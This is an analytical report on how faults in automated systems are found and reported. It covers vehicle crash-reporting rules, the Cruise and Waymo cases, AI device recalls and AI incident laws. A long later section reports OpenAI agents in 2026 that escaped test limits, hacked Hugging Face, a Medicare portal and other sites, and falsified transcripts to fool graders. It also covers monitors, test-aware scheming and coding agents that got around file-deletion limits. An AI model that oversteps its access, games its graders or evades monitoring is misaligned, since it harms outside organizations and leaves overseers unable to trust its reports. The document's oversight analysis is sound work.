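The Raines can cite 377 flagged messages because OpenAI ran the checks that flagged them. They would have less evidence if the company had scanned nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client not to test its system, since a bad result can prove that the client knew about the fault. Companies may choose not to look for faults if penalties are much higher for known ones.

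In the Rite Aid complaint, by contrast, the FTC treated the alleged failure to test as part of the unfair practice. Under that theory, a company's ignorance of problems it didn't test for is a ground for liability rather than a defence, but no court has ruled on the theory.

Which effect is stronger depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to find the fault. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has a serious fault. A reliable test costs $100,000 and a repair costs $1 million, so testing and repairing any fault would cost $300,000 on average. If the company doesn't test, and outsiders have a 5% chance of proving any fault, it has a 1% chance of being penalized. The penalty would have to exceed $30 million before testing became cheaper. If outsiders had a 50% chance, the penalty would only have to exceed $3 million.

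SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and iTutorGroup for $365,000. Settlements of that size would rarely be enough to make a company test its systems, although lost customers and bans add to the pressure. Internal testing and outside scrutiny therefore aren't substitutes, because a company has much more reason to test when journalists, auditors and regulators are likely to find what it misses.

An extra penalty for known faults doesn't change this calculation for a company that would repair whatever it found. It deters testing by a company that expects to leave the fault in place, but that company's tests would have done the public little good anyway. The more serious worry is that a lender that tests its model and fixes it at once still creates evidence that everyone it rejected in the previous five years could use against it.

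US lending law has tried to deal with this. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds can often keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. This protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, and not statistical analyses of existing loan files, which are the natural way to check a scoring model. Extending it to such analyses would probably lead to more testing, but it would also make it harder for people to prove that the old model had wrongly rejected them. A fair extension would keep the analysis confidential but require the lender to reconsider those applicants.

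The case for discouragement is stronger when a company monitors its users. A company can fix a flaw it finds in a scoring model, but each account it flags requires a decision about the user that a court may later hold against it. According to Osler, nothing in Bill C-34 would require companies to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot company could respond to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits by reviewing fewer accounts. The bill's emergency rule would limit this, because a chatbot can't break off a dangerous conversation unless something detects the danger. But software could detect it without any employee reading the messages, and then nobody at the company would know enough to call the police.

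## Incident reports required by law

A company that finds a fault in its own system usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone. Some laws instead oblige it to send an incident report to an authority. Such a law has to settle five things:

- the trigger, meaning the event that the company must report;
- the deadline;
- who receives the report;
- what the recipient does with it;
- the penalty for staying silent.

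The kinds of events that trigger a report largely determine whether the law uncovers failures that no outsider would have found. If a company has to report only deaths and injuries, a victim, hospital or police officer will usually already know that something happened.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Driving has the longest public record of required incident reports. On June 29, 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

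NHTSA's older reporting rules depended on outsiders. Carmakers had to report a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect, and they sent in those reports only once a quarter, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company has five days to report a crash if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report many less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, including single-vehicle crashes that caused little damage.

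The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts, so it can't delay the report by investigating first. The fine for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a company that hid one crash could owe $1 million after 36 days. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

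NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that an analyst needs 15 minutes each for three quarters of them and two hours each for the rest, a total of 6,582 hours a year, or the work of three or four people. The agency puts the cost at about $708,000, not counting any investigation that follows, which is low for what it calls a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems.

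Some of the information in required reports would be hard to get any other way. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software could let them hit gates and chains. Nobody had been hurt. NHTSA's investigation relied partly on the company's crash reports, and outsiders seldom report low-speed bumps against parking gates.

The figures are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker of driver assistance may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts the company. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on owners and learns of 20. The first will look almost five times as dangerous only because it monitors its cars better. Companies also don't have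 to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

### Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

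The crash was in the news within hours, and early reports wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. The company had a video that proved otherwise, and its executives concentrated on correcting that error. The public didn't know about the dragging.

Most of what is known about Cruise's handling of the incident comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Still, much of the report is unflattering to the firm's clients, which makes those parts more believable.

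More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. The call with NHTSA had connection problems. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

Cruise also briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video shown to the department ended when the car first stopped. Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, and a forensic review couldn't determine which video they had shown. Both sides agree that Cruise didn't point out the dragging.

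That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and filed its written crash report, which at the time was due within a day. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal, who later said he hadn't known about the dragging, drafted an account that left it out, and the colleagues who revised the draft didn't add it. In an October 10 update, Cruise said there was nothing new. It first reported the dragging in writing on November 3, after GM had pressed it to.

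NHTSA noticed the omission when it watched the video. The DMV then learned of the dragging from NHTSA, a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023). On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because of both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it.

The fines came later and were small. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid California's utilities commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 criminal fine and an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more than the $2.1 million in fines, because it could no longer run its driverless service in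 its home city. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company's admission carries more weight than its own lawyers' conclusion.

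The notice entry for the Cruise case is "company, 2023" because a Cruise contractor photographed the trail of blood that night. The proof entry lists both the company and the regulator because Cruise's video showed the dragging and NHTSA spotted it. The action entry is "regulator".

Cruise's first two written reports would have misled a regulator who relied on them. The reporting duty was still useful because it made the omission an offence that NHTSA and the prosecutors could punish. But the case suggests that regulators should ask for recordings as well as a company's own description. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends that developers of AI agents keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. NHTSA also reported that Cruise had amended four other crash reports to add detail, so the first two were probably not the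 only incomplete reports it filed.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around a stopped bus, past its extended stop arm and near students getting off. The car hit nobody. NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo didn't have to report the incident.

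A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation into Waymo on October 17, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

After the news from Atlanta, Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its bus cameras. Travis Pickford, a district police official, said the bus drivers had not reported anything about Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place to solve the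 problem.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, sent on November 24, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it had fixed the software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had identified a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue. The company said it had updated the software on November 17 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers. On December 10 it notified NHTSA of the recall, a software update covering 3,067 vehicles.

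After the update, another Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, because a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to the car's request for help, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The NTSB added a March 25 incident to the same investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports.

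The notice entry is "journalists, 2025" because NHTSA acted on a media report. The proof entry includes the school district, whose cameras showed that the Atlanta incident was part of a pattern, and Waymo, which found the cause. The action entry is "regulator" because the recall came during NHTSA's investigation. Waymo's cars film their surroundings, so the company could have searched its own recordings for stopped school buses, but no published source shows whether it had done so before the Atlanta video. The district used its cameras to catch any driver who passed a stopped bus, so they could record violations by Waymo's cars regardless of whether the company checked its own recordings.

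The investigation of Cruise had begun in a similar way. In October 2023, when NHTSA started examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it cited four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the agency knew of the other two only from social media.

Requiring companies to report more than crashes would help. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report citations and observed traffic violations as well as crashes. If the general order had included the same requirement, Waymo would have had to report any illegal pass it knew about. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses and that no comparable system is widely used for AI.

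### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical device law already has a trigger of this kind. Manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

Manufacturers also report many recalls to the FDA. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorized by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, followed by a device that stopped working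 or worked with a delay.

The early recalls suggest that testing before authorization missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. In the study, recalls were more common among devices that hadn't been clinically validated, meaning tested on real patients or their data. But a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a fault in the scanner itself, so the 182 recalls aren't all AI failures.

Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse or more widely used. These companies may also have more staff looking for faults, in which case a small company with no recalls could be the greater concern. Recall counts don't show which of these explanations apply, for the same reason that NHTSA's crash counts can't be used to rank carmakers.

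### Duties on AI developers

General AI developers now face reporting laws too. The definitions below follow Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice, December 2027 |
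| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 will apply to few systems. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

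The European trigger is the broadest of the three because it includes breaches of fundamental rights. If a hiring tool illegally rejected women but physically hurt nobody, the incident could be reportable in Europe but would not be in California.

California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
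- a catastrophic risk results in harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders would have almost no chance of seeing such an event, so a reporting duty could add the most here. But this is also the vaguest of the four. The developer judges whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an interest in concluding that it hasn't.

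The other three leave large gaps. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal in June 2026, the company did not tell the government until September. SB 53 probably would not have required a report of a breach that injured nobody, and it does not require developers to warn foreign governments.

California can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. Such a fine means little to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though publicity about a concealed incident might hurt it more. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can read a developer's incident log could check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

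The public knows very little about what developers have reported. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymized summaries every year, starting in 2027. New York's reporting requirement hasn't begun, and the EU's AI Office doesn't publish the reports it receives. NHTSA, by contrast, puts its crash reports online with some details removed. Outsiders can use them to look for patterns the agency has missed.

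### Too few reports or too many

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adverse-event reporting for AI, which regulators already use for medicines and vehicles. Regulators know far less than companies about how AI systems fail in use, so they struggle to separate real dangers from speculative ones. Reporting would give them evidence without first requiring an expensive licensing system. The expense matters because regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

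The cost of NHTSA's programme supports this argument, but cars are an unusually easy case because a car can record its own airbag going off. A chatbot company usually doesn't learn that a user has died, so a duty to report deaths would miss many of them.

Requiring reports of warning signs instead could easily produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 750,000 people a week if it has 500 million weekly users. A regulator that spent 15 minutes on each person would need about 4,700 full-time staff for this one problem at this one company. It would be more practical to require totals, a random sample of anonymized conversations, and a full report whenever the company learns of a death.

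Gailmard and colleagues worry that broad or ambiguous triggers will discourage companies from taking part or give regulators too many poor reports. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few clearly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but it could miss cases like Waymo's. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone might well count as a lesser harm, and Waymo would have had little reason to report 19 examples voluntarily. A regulator could add specific near misses to the mandatory list as it learns about them.

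Regulators can also check for under-reporting by comparing a company's reports with records the company doesn't control, such as Austin's bus footage in Waymo's case. Hospital records could serve the same purpose for medical devices. Most hiring tools have no such record, and an employer or supplier that has never compared rejection rates for men and women may not know it has anything to report.

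## Failures of advanced AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a model that works on a task on its own, often for hours, using tools such as a web browser. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Nobody had lost a job, a loan or a benefit, so the people who usually complain about faulty systems had no reason to, and someone else had to notice the break-ins.

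Many of the agents were running in a developer's own training or evaluations, so unlike Rite Aid's cameras, they weren't strictly deployed AI systems. But the computers the agents got into belonged to outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that separated serious warnings from routine ones. The company's staff could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were or which model they used.

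Hugging Face used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The safety filters on commercial models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers instead.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent passing messages through a shared system and others reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to one of the tests. The staff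 on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 17, the day after the break-in was announced, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents inside its own network. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

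The notice entry for the break-in is "people harmed, 2026", with Hugging Face as the victim. The earlier warnings inside OpenAI are another case of staff seeing a problem and carrying on. The proof came from both companies' records. The action entry is "company" because OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the research model.

OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this investigation, so the result is weak evidence that the software would catch something new.

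OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

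The three researchers had far better access than Guidehouse gets at Meta. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, so much text that they had to leave a lot of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". However, OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note disclosing the removal.

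METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions. An auditor that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company pays it nothing.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found that an agent had also broken into a Services Australia website. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

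| Australian date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
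| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told, nine days after the email | 92 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed, then broke into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

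OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days to document the break-in, and at least another 29 to tell Australia. The last nine passed after the Australian government had been told. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

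OpenAI could also have contacted the government through a better channel than an inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met the company's Sam Altman earlier that September. Services Australia also moved slowly, first asking OpenAI for details on September 22, a week after confirming the flaw.

The notice entry is "company, 2026" because the published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email. But OpenAI found the break-in during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, OpenAI might still not have read the evidence in its logs.

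### What outsiders found

Meanwhile, outside researchers had been finding traces of OpenAI's agents in public records. Some agents had posted on other people's websites or sent requests through public web services, and anyone can read the records these sites keep.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, described about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so it had few readers to complain. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that they had known about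 the episode for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

A week later, a group that included Nightingale reported that agents had opened many fake accounts in May on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI said the agents weren't supposed to have web access and had used the site to collect public data (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*). The agents had also tried at least six times to exploit a flaw that could have exposed other users' credentials. The RubyGems team found no evidence that they had succeeded.

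Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, traced the activity back furthest. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a web security service and found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents. The requests began no later than March 6, with weaker evidence from November 2025. In May and June, agents working on ordinary research tasks tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a data service called Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

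Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents from the wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. The circumstantial evidence is good: the two sets of agents shared targets, methods and timing, and much of the activity on the security service fell sharply on the same day as activity on the wiki. The researchers don't make the same direct link for New Mexico, and they are less sure that the November requests came from the same agents.

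The March date is awkward for OpenAI because its technical report starts with an event on May 8, though the two accounts don't contradict each other, since that report covers only the background to the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce also found similar activity as late as September 16, four weeks after OpenAI had announced stricter controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on these findings, and raises the possibility that the company itself doesn't know how far the activity went.

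On September 30 the lab published more findings, this time mainly from a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17, including a crude, failed hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone can write such a tag, but few people outside OpenAI had heard of its stray agents in June, so there was little reason to fake one. Almost all the tagged requests also fitted a single public benchmark question about school counselors and racial harassment in four states.

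The same archive held 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, mostly for information on divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests were attempts to find or exploit a security weakness. Transluce says it can't confidently attribute these to OpenAI.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, later counted 55 websites from which it says OpenAI's agents took data between March and September 20. Most of the data was public. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings. OpenAI said it was investigating and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

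In its two reports, Transluce found only attempts that had apparently failed and no sign that agents had obtained non-public data. It warned that public records are incomplete and might not show a successful attack. The Medicare break-in succeeded, and the details of what the agent did came from OpenAI's own review.

### The cases OpenAI published

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and said it was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first published under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of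 the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Outsiders also helped find some of the failures in testing. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

Nobody knows how many cases are missing from both OpenAI's list and the researchers'. Capture–recapture could in principle estimate the number, but OpenAI searched its records after outsiders had exposed some of the incidents. The lists therefore aren't independent, and the estimate would probably be too low.

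These disclosures don't show that OpenAI's agents are the worst behaved. Anthropic's model attacked three outside organizations during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI also made its agents easier to identify by confirming that the wiki agents were its own, which let Transluce match other activity to them. Agents would be harder to trace to a developer that had confirmed nothing.

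### Investigations in three places

The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. That law fits a company misleading customers about its product's safety better than it fits OpenAI's research model breaking into Hugging Face's servers, because Hugging Face wasn't harmed as a customer. The FTC could still ask whether the developers' public statements about safety were true.

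Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. According to Information Age, the breach has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information in October. It had found the documents they volunteered earlier insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act only since August 2, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

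It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act exempts research, and some lawyers say this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

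A research exemption makes sense for tests that stay inside the lab. Developers need to find out whether a model can hack before they release it, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a fine. But if a model hacks someone else's server during a test, the owner suffers the same harm as in any other hack. The exemption fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also available to customers. And if the exemption covers everything a developer does internally, the Commission will have the least power over models that only the developer can use, which may be the most capable ones.

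### A clean result from a weak test

Developers and researchers also test models for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) warns that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous model could pass.

A clean test result is weak evidence of safety if the test would probably have missed the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the test catches 95% of dangerous models, but only to about 11% if it catches half of them. New York City's review of hiring audits had the same weakness, but the state could check the city's work by reviewing the same 32 companies. By contrast, few outsiders can repeat a developer's tests on an unreleased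 model.

### Transcripts that users post

When an agent is in ordinary use, a user is often watching and can catch it misbehaving. In a study published in April, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X as screenshots or links to conversations. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, about one for every 260 transcripts.

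The total includes behaviour that was misaligned or covert, but not necessarily both, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction could count. Some cases were serious for the people involved, such as coding agents that got around restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones. None of the cases found was catastrophic.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may also have been using agents more, so the study doesn't establish whether a given agent had become more likely to misbehave.

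This method is cheap, works for every developer's models and requires no one's permission. According to the study, it can also be much faster than incident databases, which may take months to add a case. But users can post only what they notice, so the better an agent conceals something, the less likely it is to appear in the study. The method also misses agents in developers' internal tests, which customers don't see.

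### Failures without a complainant

These cases partly repeat the older pattern. Staff saw early signs at OpenAI, as they had at Rite Aid and the Dutch tax authority. Outsiders made the wiki episode public before the company did, and government agencies later asked for records. These cases differ most from the older ones in who was harmed and what that party could see.

Hugging Face had a security team and a working alarm, but most of the other targets had less reason to notice anything. The Department of Education heard about the hacking attempt from Transluce 100 days after it happened and said it had observed no effect on its services. That is reassuring about the damage, but it also gave the department little reason to complain. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, knows that she didn't get the job, even if she never learns that software scored her.

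Outside researchers can see only some of what agents do. They found these agents because the agents had used services that keep public records. If OpenAI blocks its agents from those services, researchers will lose that evidence, whether or not the agents have stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The rest of the evidence is in the developer's logs and in the logs of targets who may not know to check them.

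Agents can also tamper with the evidence, unlike Rite Aid's cameras, which made thousands of mistakes but didn't edit the alert log. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale and apparently to fool the software that graded them. That figure excludes any falsifications METR didn't detect.

### How much the logs can show

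These failures are probably still easier to trace than a biased hiring score. An applicant needs thousands of other people's results to show a pattern, and the records may lack necessary facts, as the Workday data lacked ages. A break-in is wrong by itself, so an investigator can identify one from a single transcript, which can contain the agent's task, its actions and often its written reasoning. OpenAI found an eight-week-old break-in among billions of runs. An employer that had kept no data on applicants' race could not go back and find discrimination in the same way.

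This depends on which records the developer keeps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* matches possible causes of an incident to the records needed to check them, which include system documentation as well as logs of the agent's actions. For example, someone trying to explain the Medicare break-in would want to know which safeguards OpenAI had turned off, and the transcript alone might not show that.

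Someone also has to search the logs. Suppose a monitor reads a billion runs and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have 100,000 false alarms to check, which at 15 minutes each would take about 13 people a year. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in a million, one person could check them all in about six weeks. A developer can reach such a low error rate more easily when it knows what to look for, and OpenAI improved its monitors only after the Hugging Face incident gave it examples.

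METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. But outsiders can read a developer's logs only with the developer's permission, unless a regulator or court intervenes.

Other organizations' records are a useful check because the developer doesn't control them. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly by comparing the credentials it had found with the ones Hugging Face had replaced, and the wiki's edit history preserved posts that were no longer on its pages. But such records have to be kept long enough. An agency that deleted its web logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant ones more than seven weeks before an email like the one to Services Australia arrived.
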